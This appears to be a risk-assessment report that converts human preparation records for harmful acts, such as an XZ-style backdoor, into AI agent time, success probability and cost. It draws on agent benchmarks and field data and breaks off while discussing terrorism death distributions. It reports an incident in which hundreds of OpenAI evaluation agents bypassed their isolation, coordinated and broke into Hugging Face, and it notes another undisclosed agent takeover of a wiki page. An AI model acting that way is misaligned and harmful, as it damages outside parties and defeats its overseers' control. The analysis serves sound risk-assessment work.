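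Splitting also helps only if each run has enough tokens. Ten runs beat one once the total budget reached about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but not until 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. This differs from RE-Bench, where pooling short runs made sense in some conditions, and it suggests that recent agents make better use of long, uninterrupted runs.

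Longer runs are of limited help because an agent can stop producing new answers before it uses up its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that received feedback on whether each answer was right solved the task in 69% of runs. Another 31% of runs ended in repeated answers, and only 0.3% used up their budget, so doubling the budget would have changed almost nothing.

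### Who checks the attempts

Every figure for ten short runs assumes that a person or an automatic test can identify the successful one. Without such a check, an operator who picks one of the ten answers at random succeeds no more often than with a single attempt. Automatic tests take almost no time or money to run. On tasks without them, a person may have to check the answers, and the conversion should then include that person's hours.

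McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of minimal feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing models to submit further answers raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points when they were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. The second figure is generous because it counts a question as solved if any of the answers was correct. When the team counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, an AI model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so a checker need not always be human.

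Feedback also has to come early enough to use. Someone preparing for a one-time act can retry only the parts they can test beforehand.

Where a good checker exists, the main benefit of running attempts in parallel is speed. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Running all 12 at once and stopping at the first success would cost between $600 and $700, if spending is steady throughout a run. The result would arrive about ten hours earlier than from a typical single run, at four times the price. Adding more copies can't make this much faster, since even the fastest run needs some minimum time.

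### Dividing the work

Several agents can also work on different parts of one project. Every part then has to succeed, whereas with retries one success is enough. If a project has ten parts and each agent gets its part right 95% of the time, the whole project is right only about 60% of the time unless somebody finds and fixes the errors. The parts also have to fit together, and each agent has to read the shared background, so total token use goes up.

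The time saved by adding agents depends on how much of the work must be done in order. If that fraction is *s*, *k* agents need at least *s* + (1 − *s*) / *k* of the time that one agent needs. For example, if one agent would take 20 hours and 30% of the work must be done in order, ten agents would need at least 7.4 hours, a hundred would need at least 6.1, and adding more could not reduce the time below 6 hours.

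This fraction is probably high for the long tasks that matter most here, because METR's definition of a task excludes work that splits up easily. Preparation would divide well if it consisted of separate errands, but not if each discovery determined the next step.

Two observations from NanoGPT hint at how much extra capacity helps. When METR gave each agent four machines instead of one and let it run experiments in parallel, the agents spent their token budgets about twice as fast because they waited less. METR's impression was that they also tried slightly more ambitious experiments. Of the 38 people who contributed to the speedrun, ten produced 90% of the improvement. Neither observation comes from a controlled test of a team. McFadyen and colleagues tested only independent attempts, so their results don't measure what agents gain from sharing a plan or building on one another's work.

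### The price of a human year

People's returns to time also change, but for other reasons. One NanoGPT contributor spent about 70 hours on his first improvement, mostly learning the project, and about ten minutes on his last, which he called unrepresentative. Both contributors whom METR interviewed said that improvements had not become quicker to find overall. Their tools and intuition got better, but the remaining ideas got harder, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A beginner in a field with plenty of easy ideas left, however, could get far more from the second half of a year than from the first.

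METR estimates that the whole speedrun took 1,650 hours, close to a human working year, and its central estimate is that the best agent run was worth 22 of those hours. At that rate, matching the year would take 75 runs, which would cost $750,000 and last 375 days if done one after another. But under METR's apple-picking model, most of the 75 runs would find the same few improvements, and no number of runs would reproduce the year's work. If the work had consisted of separate tasks that the agent could easily do, the multiplication would have been roughly right, and 75 agents could have finished in five days. A human year of work therefore doesn't convert to a fixed number of agent hours.

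## Field records of agents in real work and real incidents

In a budget experiment, researchers choose the problem and decide in advance what counts as a gain, but at work people give agents whatever needs doing that day. Lee points out that real tasks are often tied to other tasks, that the goal may change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Field records capture these conditions. They are relevant to converting a lone person's project because such a project was just as messy. The records' main weakness is that the organisations running the agents decide what to count and what to publish.

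### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published its most detailed figures in November 2026. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of its agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success varied much more by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

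| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Success rates differ less between broader categories. From August to October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of infrastructure-building tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

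Doubling the length of a task lowered success by 11 percentage points in October, while success rates for the best and worst kinds of work differ by 54 points. Length may explain part of that gap, since monitoring tasks could be shorter. Still, knowing what a person was doing may be more useful to an assessor than knowing how many hours they worked.

The human hours in these figures are estimates, unlike METR's timed attempts. For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts work sessions. The classifier judged success only where it could find out what had happened, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a human would probably take. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for November, so some of these details may have changed.

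Leaving out uncertain outcomes can distort the success rate a lot. If 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Some apparent successes also turn out to be failures. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In October, for example, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Anyone judging the manuscripts on the day of release could easily have counted all of them as successes.

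The September data also include help from people, who intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months covered. An agent working alone would not have had that help, so the September success rates are too high for converting a lone person's project. The November rates suit this better.

Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but only for one period, so the chart can't show a trend. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

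### Agent workdays

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run, counting eight hours of continuous agent work as one agent workday. In October agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays (45.6 hours) per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). That is equivalent to about two agents running around the clock for every researcher. Use comes in bursts, and by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, while more than 10% had at least 16.

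In September OpenAI had reported 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is 24.8 hours of combined running time, including agents that other agents started, and doesn't mean that one AI did three days of human work in a day. The October figure of 5.7 agent workdays is per calendar day, which is about 8 per working day for someone who works five days out of seven. Per working day, agent use grew by a factor of about 2.6 between mid-August and October, not the 1.8 given by comparing the two figures directly.

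An agent workday measures clock time, not work done, so it can't be used to convert agents' running time into human time. For that, OpenAI would have to publish the hours humans would need for the tasks agents completed, divided by all the hours agents ran, including those spent on failures.

The median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at list prices. Dividing this by the average daily running time of 45.6 hours gives $53 an hour, about a third of the $150 that METR assumes for a person. The average cost per agent hour is probably well above $53, because $2,400 is a median and the heaviest-using tenth of researchers spent at least $23,000 a day.

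TechRadar gives one direct comparison in calendar time, reporting that researchers can now test experimental tools in a day instead of several. That speed is for researchers working with agents, so it is weak evidence of how fast an agent would be without the researcher, who still decides what to test. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Infobae reports that the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, although for GPT-6.2 Astra some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. A lone actor also has to do the planning and come up with the ideas, which success rates on delegated tasks mostly don't measure.

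### Naam's estimate of 9 and 16 minutes

Naam makes the strongest criticism of benchmark horizons from field data in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are about 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October.

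These benchmark horizons are extrapolations. Naam derives them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. He uses the rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index, so an error of five points would double or halve the gap. The METR chart he begins with ends at four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Compared with that figure, the gaps would be 27 times for Google and 15 times for OpenAI, though this compares an older model with newer ones.

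OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check of the field side. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. METR's standard curve, drawn through the success rates at those two points, gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March horizon | October horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

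The October figure at 80% matches Naam's partly by luck, because only his includes an upward adjustment.

The slow growth that Naam describes appears in the 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon doubles about every five months. This is slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's latest tasks, but not drastically so. The 80% horizon is also much less certain, because it lies far below both ranges of task length. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would rise only from 2.2 to 2.3 hours. Data on shorter tasks would make the 80% figure more reliable. With only these two ranges, an assessor should use the 50% figure.

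Errors in the estimated human times also affect the 80% horizon most. If some tasks in the two-to-four-hour group really take 20 minutes and others take two days, success appears to fall more slowly with task length than it does, and the flatter curve puts the 80% horizon at a much shorter task length. If the October curve were as steep as the March one and still passed through 46% at 2.8 hours, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes.

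Some requests are also ambiguous or impossible, and an agent's failure on them is weak evidence of its ability. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, the two-point curve gives an 80% horizon of 26 minutes for the rest, and if 20% were impossible, it gives 44 minutes. Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure for such requests and for faulty tools, so correcting his 16 minutes again would count the same problem twice. Such a correction can account for a factor of two or three, but not for a factor of 33.

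Removing ambiguous requests may be a mistake. A person working alone on his own project knows roughly what he wants, but someone who hands the project to an agent has to explain it, and misunderstandings are then one of the drawbacks of using an agent.

The gap could depend most on whose hours the companies estimated. METR's times are those of skilled people new to a project, and Naam accepts that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google estimated the time of researchers who know their own systems, a tenfold correction would leave a gap of about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google. Using the factor of 5 to 18 between METR's contractors and maintainers instead would leave a gap of 2 to 7 times for OpenAI and 2 to 8 times for Google. But OpenAI writes only of the time "a human would take". If its classifier assumed an ordinary programmer, this correction doesn't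 apply and the full gap remains.

The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and all requests are one or the other. If monitoring grows from a quarter of requests to half, the overall success rate rises from 38.5% to 52% with no change in the model.

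Task selection could also bias the success rate in either direction. Researchers learn what agents do badly and presumably stop asking for it, which raises the rate. But someone who runs 16 agents at once can reasonably try a task with a 25% chance of success, because a failure takes very little of their attention. Many such attempts would make the agents look weaker than they are.

Naam is right that an assessor can't apply a benchmark horizon directly to everyday work, but I think he overstates the gap in ability. Much of that gap could come from comparing a specialist's hours with a newcomer's. His claim about slow growth also depends heavily on the 80% threshold.

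### Evidence that AI speeds up development

Other data from AI companies seem to contradict Naam. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. An agent can therefore lead a task it could not have finished alone. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

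METR also examined Anthropic from the inside and, in its assessment of 5 November, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi takes this as a sign that AI could soon drive its own development, or recursive self-improvement (RSI). He writes that a simple extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away.

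The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the public version. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's data have the same problem. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but its computing capacity had also grown significantly since 2025. To separate the effect of agents from that of computing capacity, a company would need comparable teams with the same computing resources, some with agents and some without.

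Even if the acceleration is real, agents may still fail often. Suppose a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks and agents complete 46% of them on average, saving 13.8 hours of work. If writing each request and checking each result takes half an hour, the researcher still saves a net 8.8 hours. An agent working alone on a single long project has nobody to catch its failures, so a company's overall speed-up is a poor basis for converting one person's preparation time into agent task time.

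### The port of Bun

Agents have nevertheless completed very large projects with little supervision. About 50 agent workflows ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, working through 535,496 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

The equivalent human time depends on how fast a person could port the code. At 1,000 finished lines a day, one programmer would need about 535 working days, or just over two years. At 100 lines a day, it would take 21 years. Both speeds are assumptions, and the actual speed would depend on how much of the code a person could translate line by line and how much they would have to redesign.

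The agents may not have been especially fast. If all 50 workflows ran day and night, they ran for 13,200 hours in total. The person would need about 4,300 hours at the higher speed and 43,000 at the lower one. Each workflow would then have worked at between about a third and three times the person's speed, and most of the reduction from years to days would have come from running 50 at once. If the workflows were idle part of the time, they were faster than this while working.

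A port is close to an ideal project for agents. The old program defines what the new one should do, and programmers can compare the two automatically. Agents can also translate many files separately. With a reliable test for each part, even a 35% success rate is tolerable, because an agent can retry the parts that fail. Most tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate probably have no such test.

Google is using Argon agents for similar work. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* describes migrations from C and C++ to Rust, ranging from tens of thousands of lines to more than 800,000 for the core of an operating system. Google audits the new code automatically and manually, tests it in emulation and verifies it further before using it. These checks can take much longer than writing the code, so the agents' writing time may be only a small part of the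 project's total time.

People also hear more about successful ports than abandoned ones. The Bun case shows that such a project is possible in 11 days, but not how often similar attempts would succeed.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. That day, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that provided the computing environments for training. It later paused part of its training for two weeks.

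METR's separate report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, about 58 per agent, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

These counts don't include a human preparation time, and possible conversions vary widely. The attack lasted three days at most. If all 700 agents had run throughout, they would have run for 50,400 hours in total, which is as many hours as one person would work in about 25 years at METR's full-time rate of 167 hours a month. This is an upper limit on their running time, since many agents may have joined late or stopped early. An hour of running time also need not equal an hour of human work, and many agents may have repeated what others had already done.

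It would be more useful to know how long one skilled person would have needed to get the same result. The closest task with a human time is AISI's simulated network, at 20 hours, but a real company has active defenders and could take much longer. The 50,400-hour figure is about 2,500 times as long, and the published counts don't show whether the answer lies between the two or, if it does, where.

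Even a good estimate of those hours would not give a preparation span, which for a person also includes learning, waiting and indecision. OpenAI had already provided the computers and the assignment the agents were working on, and the three days do not include the hours its staff spent preparing the evaluation.

It is also hard to say what each agent instance did, because the agents shared messages and files. OpenAI started many separate runs, so there were about 1,200 instances by the definition used here, which counts the notes an instance carries forward as part of it. If one agent made a discovery, a second passed it on and a third used it, none of them did the whole task. Some of the roughly 500 agents that never joined the attack may have supplied information to those that did.

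For some purposes it is more accurate to treat the whole group as one actor with about 1,200 parallel workers. A lone person is then a poor comparison, and an organisation might be a better one. Dividing the total work by 700 would not fix the comparison, because one agent working alone for the average number of hours might never have succeeded.

The attack's short duration matters however the agents are counted. The account behind the XZ Utils backdoor was active for 29 months, during which other people could have become suspicious, whereas outsiders had three days to notice this attack before it was over. Hugging Face disclosed it only three days later, so acting faster did not keep the agents hidden for long, but by then they had already broken in.

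The public record of such incidents is also incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported in September that another swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. Most agent runs presumably involve nothing of the kind, but nobody has published how many runs had a similar opportunity. The decisions of the 700 agents who joined, out of 1,200, also can't be treated as independent, because the agents were in contact with one another. The 58% participation rate is therefore a result from one evaluation, and an assessor should not use it as the chance that any other agent would join.

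## A worked conversion of one human preparation record

Converting one record by duration, difficulty and cost shows which inputs matter most. The example record is modeled on the XZ Utils case but spans 30 months instead of 29. At an assumed ten hours a week, the person works about 1,300 hours in total. The results describe a job of this size and are not a forecast for operations like XZ Utils.

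| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation span | 30 months | Assumed, close to the XZ case |
| Effort | 10 hours a week, 1,300 in total | Assumed |
| Share of the span in which the actor's own work sets the pace (*f*) | 0.9 or 0.2 | Assumed |
| Agent's speed on that share (*s*) | 20 times | Assumed |
| Agent's 50% horizon (*h*) | 40 hours | Assumed, close to the working week reported for METR's latest tasks |
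| Slope of the success curve (*β*) | 0.6 | Average in METR's data |
| Human wage | $150 an hour, or $50 | METR's rate, and an assumed lower one |
| Token prices | $25 per million written, or $1 per million read and written | Assumed |

### Duration

If the agent does the share *f* of the span *s* times faster and everything else takes as long as before, then

new span = old span × ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

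and the whole shrinks by a factor of 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*). This is the form of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. With *s* = 20, the factor is 6.9 if *f* is 0.9 and only 1.23 if *f* is 0.2.

An agent needs to work only 1.2 times as fast as the person to reach an *s* of 20, because *s* compares the person's calendar time with the agent's. The person works 10 of the 168 hours in a week, so an agent that runs day and night at the person's speed already has an *s* of 16.8. At the token counts and speeds in the earlier logs, an agent would take 19 to 113 days to do 1,300 human hours of work, which puts *s* between 49 and 8.

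| Share *f* | New span at *s* = 8 | *s* = 20 | *s* = 49 | Infinitely fast agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.4 months | 4.4 months | 3.6 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 16.9 months | 15.8 months | 15.3 months | 15 months |
| 0.2 | 24.7 months | 24.3 months | 24.1 months | 24 months |

When *f* is 0.2, making the agent six times as fast saves less than three weeks. The remaining 24 months depend on other people. A volunteer who reviews contributions in his spare time may take a day or two weeks to reply, no matter how quickly the sender worked. Trust is even harder to speed up, because people judge a track record partly by how much time it covers. Sending twenty times as many contributions in a month would not earn as much trust as contributing for twenty months, and the reviewer would have to find time to read them all.

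*f* can't be calculated from the person's hours. If *f* is 0.2, about 1,040 of the 1,300 hours fall in months when other people determine how fast the work moves. An agent would finish that work early and then wait. In the XZ case, if only the last 35 days depended on the actor's own speed, *f* would be 0.04 and the 30 months would shrink to 29. For a person who worked mostly alone, with few deliveries or decisions to wait for, *f* would be closer to 0.9.

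The floor also applies only if the agent follows the same route as the person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took three days. If another route leads to a similar outcome without the waits, the 24 months do not indicate how long an agent needs.

### Difficulty under two rules

The job is 32.5 times as long as a task the agent completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest way to extend a horizon to longer tasks. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

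*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t* / *h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For 1,300 hours the result is 2^(−32.5), or about 2 in 10 billion.

METR's logistic curve can also be written in terms of the horizon:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*β* · log₂(*t* / *h*)))

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives the average *β* on its software and research tasks as roughly 0.6. At that slope, the odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time task length doubles. The job is five doublings above the horizon, so the odds are about 1 to 20 and the chance of success is about 5%.

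A third rule, the Weibull curve *p*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t* / *h*)^*k*), falls between them. It is the same as the half-life rule when *k* is 1, and when *k* is below 1, the failure rate declines as the task goes on.

| Human task time | Half-life | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Logistic, *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 20 hours | 71% | 63% | 65% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
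| 160 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 1,300 hours | 0.00000002% | 0.4% | 5% |

For tasks of 10 to 80 hours, the three rules give chances of success within about ten percentage points of one another. At 1,300 hours, the chance under the logistic rule is almost 300 million times the chance under the half-life rule. This is because the half-life rule halves the chance of success every 40 hours, or 32.5 times in 1,300 hours, while the logistic rule lowers the odds once each time the task length doubles, which happens only about five times between 40 and 1,300 hours.

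The rules also come from different ideas of why agents fail. In Ord's explanation, a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, get the same exponential form by treating each token as an independent chance of error. If the agent writes 182 million tokens for this job, the high end of the earlier rates, it can average no more than about one fatal error per 260 million tokens and still succeed half the time. Agents correct many of their errors, so most wrong tokens aren't fatal, but if they corrected none, that limit would apply to every error. The logistic curve gives each task a single overall difficulty instead of modeling a chain.

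Within the measured range, the logistic curve fits slightly better than the half-life rule. The half-life rule implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. A logistic curve with *β* = 0.6 gives a fifth. Ord's original comparison was informal, and he asked for a proper statistical test. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he abandoned the constant hazard rate after a reanalysis of METR's data found a *k* below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. The logistic curve also fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord still leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance.

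One rule's small advantage over the other on tasks of a few seconds to 30 hours is very weak evidence about which is better at 1,300 hours. Nobody has tested either rule on tasks that long.

### One project or an average over many

The 5% and the 2 in 10 billion can both be right, because the first may be an average across projects and the second the chance of success on a particular one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a logistic curve with this slope can arise even if the agent has a constant failure rate within each task, as long as the rate differs between tasks. Suppose the agent's half-life is 1,300 hours on one in ten 1,300-hour projects and 40 hours or less on the other nine. It then has a 50% chance of success on the one and almost no chance on the others, which averages to 5%. The logistic figure is then a reasonable estimate for a project drawn at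 random but a poor one for any particular project.

This also undermines Ord's second conclusion. If easier tasks make up a growing share of the successes as length increases, the failure rate appears to decline even though it is constant within each task. Zhao proves that no logistic or Weibull curve of success against length, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within a task.

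Repeated runs contain more information. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at one task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. Using METR's public data, Zhao found that for the typical frontier model in Time Horizon 1.1, two successes at one task were as likely as one success at a task only about 1.4 times as long. Taken at face value, this means failure becomes more likely the further an agent gets into a task.

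The result is fragile, however. It was no longer statistically clear for any of the ten frontier models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on. It also assumes that the runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks stays the same as length increases, and the data can't confirm either assumption. Even if the result holds up, it could mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time. Separating these explanations would require testing agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task. The analysis does show that METR's data give no good reason to expect an agent to become less likely to fail as it works, which would have been a convenient assumption for a 30-month record.

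People's success rates fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. In METR's human data, about half the attempts succeeded at 1.5 hours, and more than 20% still did at 12 hours. With a constant half-life of 1.5 hours, 0.4% would succeed at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which understates the gap.) Ord warns that mixing people of different ability could produce this pattern. But if the human *k* is about 0.37, as in the reanalysis he relies on, people with a 40-hour horizon would finish 8% of 1,300-hour jobs, compared with 0.4% for agents with the same horizon and a *k* of 0.6. An agent that matches a person at the 50% mark would then still be less likely to finish a long project.

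The assumed horizon matters far more under the half-life rule than under the logistic rule. If it were 80 hours instead of 40, the half-life result would rise to 1 in 78,000, while the logistic result would rise only from 5% to 8%. Naam would object that 40 hours is much too long for real work. With a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, which OpenAI's October success rates imply, the logistic rule gives 0.4% and the half-life rule gives effectively zero. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 to 1,300 hours in about 18 months, and both rules would then give 50%.

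### Parts that someone can check and retry

Everything so far treats the 1,300 hours as one attempt. Fogelson and colleagues contrast two software engineers, one who checks an agent's code every few human working hours and one who wants the agent to complete the longest possible task alone. The first engineer only needs the agent to be reliable from one check to the next.

Suppose the job splits into 65 parts of 20 hours each. The agent completes a part 71% of the time under the half-life rule and 65% under the logistic rule. If a perfect check follows each part and the agent gets up to five independent attempts at it, the agent finishes the whole job 87% of the time under the half-life rule and 69% under the logistic rule. The two rules' estimates, which had differed by a factor of 300 million, are now close because both rules are applied at 20 hours, where the data are reasonably good.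 With unlimited attempts, the agent needs an average of 1.4 or 1.5 attempts per part, depending on the rule, so repeated attempts add at most about 50% to the work.

Dividing the job helps only because failed parts can be retried. If all 65 parts must succeed the first time, the half-life rule still gives a 2 in 10 billion chance of success, because its result is the same for one long task as for many short ones with the same total length. The logistic rule gives about 1 in 2 trillion, compared with 5% if the same hours are treated as a single task. Both of its estimates can be right only if success on one part makes success on the others much more likely. An assessor who uses the logistic rule therefore has to decide what counts as one task before calculating anything.

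The quality of the checks now matters more than the choice of curve. With unlimited attempts, a check that wrongly passes one failed attempt in a hundred leaves a 70–76% chance that all 65 parts are right. If it passes one failed attempt in ten, the chance falls to 3–7%. Parts that the agent can never do are just as damaging. If 1% of parts are like that, the project has a 48% chance of containing at least one.

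In a record like the XZ case, a reviewer checks much of the work along the way, accepting ordinary contributions or sending them back. The final phase allows fewer retries. If it lasts five weeks at ten hours a week, it takes 50 hours. If the agent could retry everything else until it succeeded but had to get those 50 hours right in one attempt, the half-life rule would give a 42% chance of success and the logistic rule 45%. Both figures still assume work like METR's tasks, where nobody is watching for anything suspicious.

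If learning took the same share of the time as in the earlier example, 800 of the 1,300 hours went on learning what a professional already knows. If the model already has that knowledge, 500 hours remain, and the chance of finishing them in one attempt is 1 in 5,800 under the half-life rule and 10% under the logistic rule. Both rules depend only on the ratio of task length to horizon, so halving the hours has the same effect as doubling the horizon.

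### Cost by tokens and by wage

At the desktop-work rates given earlier, 23,000 to 140,000 output tokens per human hour, the job takes 30 to 182 million output tokens, which cost $750 to $4,600 at $25 per million. But output made up only 11.2% of the estimated cost in the logs of coding agents, and at that share the whole run costs about $7,000 to $41,000. AISI's rates for its cybersecurity tasks, which count rereading, give 2 to 4.7 billion tokens. Most of these are cheap rereads, so the average price is $1 per million and the total is $2,000 to $4,700. The token conversion therefore gives $2,000 to $41,000 for one pass through the work. Even the top of this range equals only about 17 days of agent use for the median researcher at OpenAI in October, and less than two days for someone at the 90th percentile.

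Converting the preparation time by wage gives $195,000 at $150 an hour, or $65,000 at $50 an hour for a less skilled person. This is the value of the person's labour, and an agent with the same budget would be on equal terms in money. At $1 per million tokens, $195,000 buys 195 billion tokens, which is 40 to 100 times what AISI's rates imply for the job, so "the same resources as the person" could mean either number of tokens.

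One pass usually fails, though. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive model of agent costs, compares the agent's cost per success with a human cost proportional to task length. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones and attempts are independent, the cost per success here is $43,000 to $880,000 under the logistic rule, a range that includes the human wage, and at least $12 trillion under the half-life rule. Under the half-life rule, a single undivided attempt is cheaper than a person at $150 an hour only for tasks of up to about 90 to 260 hours, depending on the token cost.

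Checking each 20-hour part brings the token cost of finishing the job back down to about $3,000 to $64,000, if the checks are perfect. If a person spends an hour on each of the 92 to 101 checks, that adds roughly $15,000, which is most of the total cost at the lower token prices.

### The answers for one record

All the rows below start from the same 30 months and 1,300 hours. For a record like this one, the duration with *f* = 0.2 is the most dependable result because it hardly changes with the agent's speed, and the single-attempt success rates are the least dependable.

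| Conversion | Condition | Agent equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Running time for the work alone | Token rates and speeds from shorter tasks | 19 to 113 days |
| Calendar time | Own work sets the pace for 90% of the span | 4.4 months |
| Calendar time | Own work sets the pace for 20% of the span | 24 months |
| Success in one attempt | Half-life rule | 2 in 10 billion |
| Success in one attempt | Logistic rule | 5% |
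| Success in one attempt, without 800 hours of learning | Half-life or logistic rule | 1 in 5,800, or 10% |
| Success with perfect checks every 20 hours | Up to five attempts per part | 87% (half-life) or 69% (logistic) |
| Cost of one pass | Token prices | $2,000 to $41,000 |
| Budget equal to the person's labour | $50 to $150 an hour | $65,000 to $195,000 |
| Cost per success, undivided | Logistic rule | $43,000 to $880,000 |
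| Cost per success, undivided | Half-life rule | At least $12 trillion |

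## Human time as the axis of a damage distribution

Converting a human record gives an assessor a position on the human time axis. To estimate a probability of harm from that position, the assessor also needs the curve of human outcomes there, P(*H* ≥ *h* | *t*, *r*), and must assume the curve holds for AI agents too. Researchers know little about how the curve changes with preparation time, and the assumption fails in several ways. Some of these failures make AI look more dangerous than it is, and others less.

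### Counting past cases

To build the curve, an assessor sorts past cases by how long the person prepared and what resources they had. Suppose 200 people prepared for six months to two years with little money and no special training. Of these, 50 killed at least one person, 8 killed at least ten, and none killed a hundred. For this group, the chance of at least one death is 25% and of at least ten is 4%. The chance of at least a hundred could still be 1.5%, since at that rate a group of 200 would contain no such case about one time in twenty.

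The count must include people whom the police stopped or whose attempts failed, recorded as causing no harm. Because everyone in the count intended harm, an assessor who applies the curve to an AI agent must multiply by the chance that the agent attempts such an act, which human records do not contain.

Real records cover too few people for this kind of counting. If preparation times were available for the 120 people in the European project, dividing them by four lengths of preparation and three levels of resources would leave an average of ten people per group. Hardly any of the 120 would have killed many people, so the upper end of the curve has to come from a formula fitted to more data.

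### The shape of the tail

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed a database of more than 28,000 terrorist events from 1968 to June 2006. In 9,101 of them at least one person died, and the average among these was 4.35 deaths. From 12 deaths upwards, the frequency of events followed a power law:

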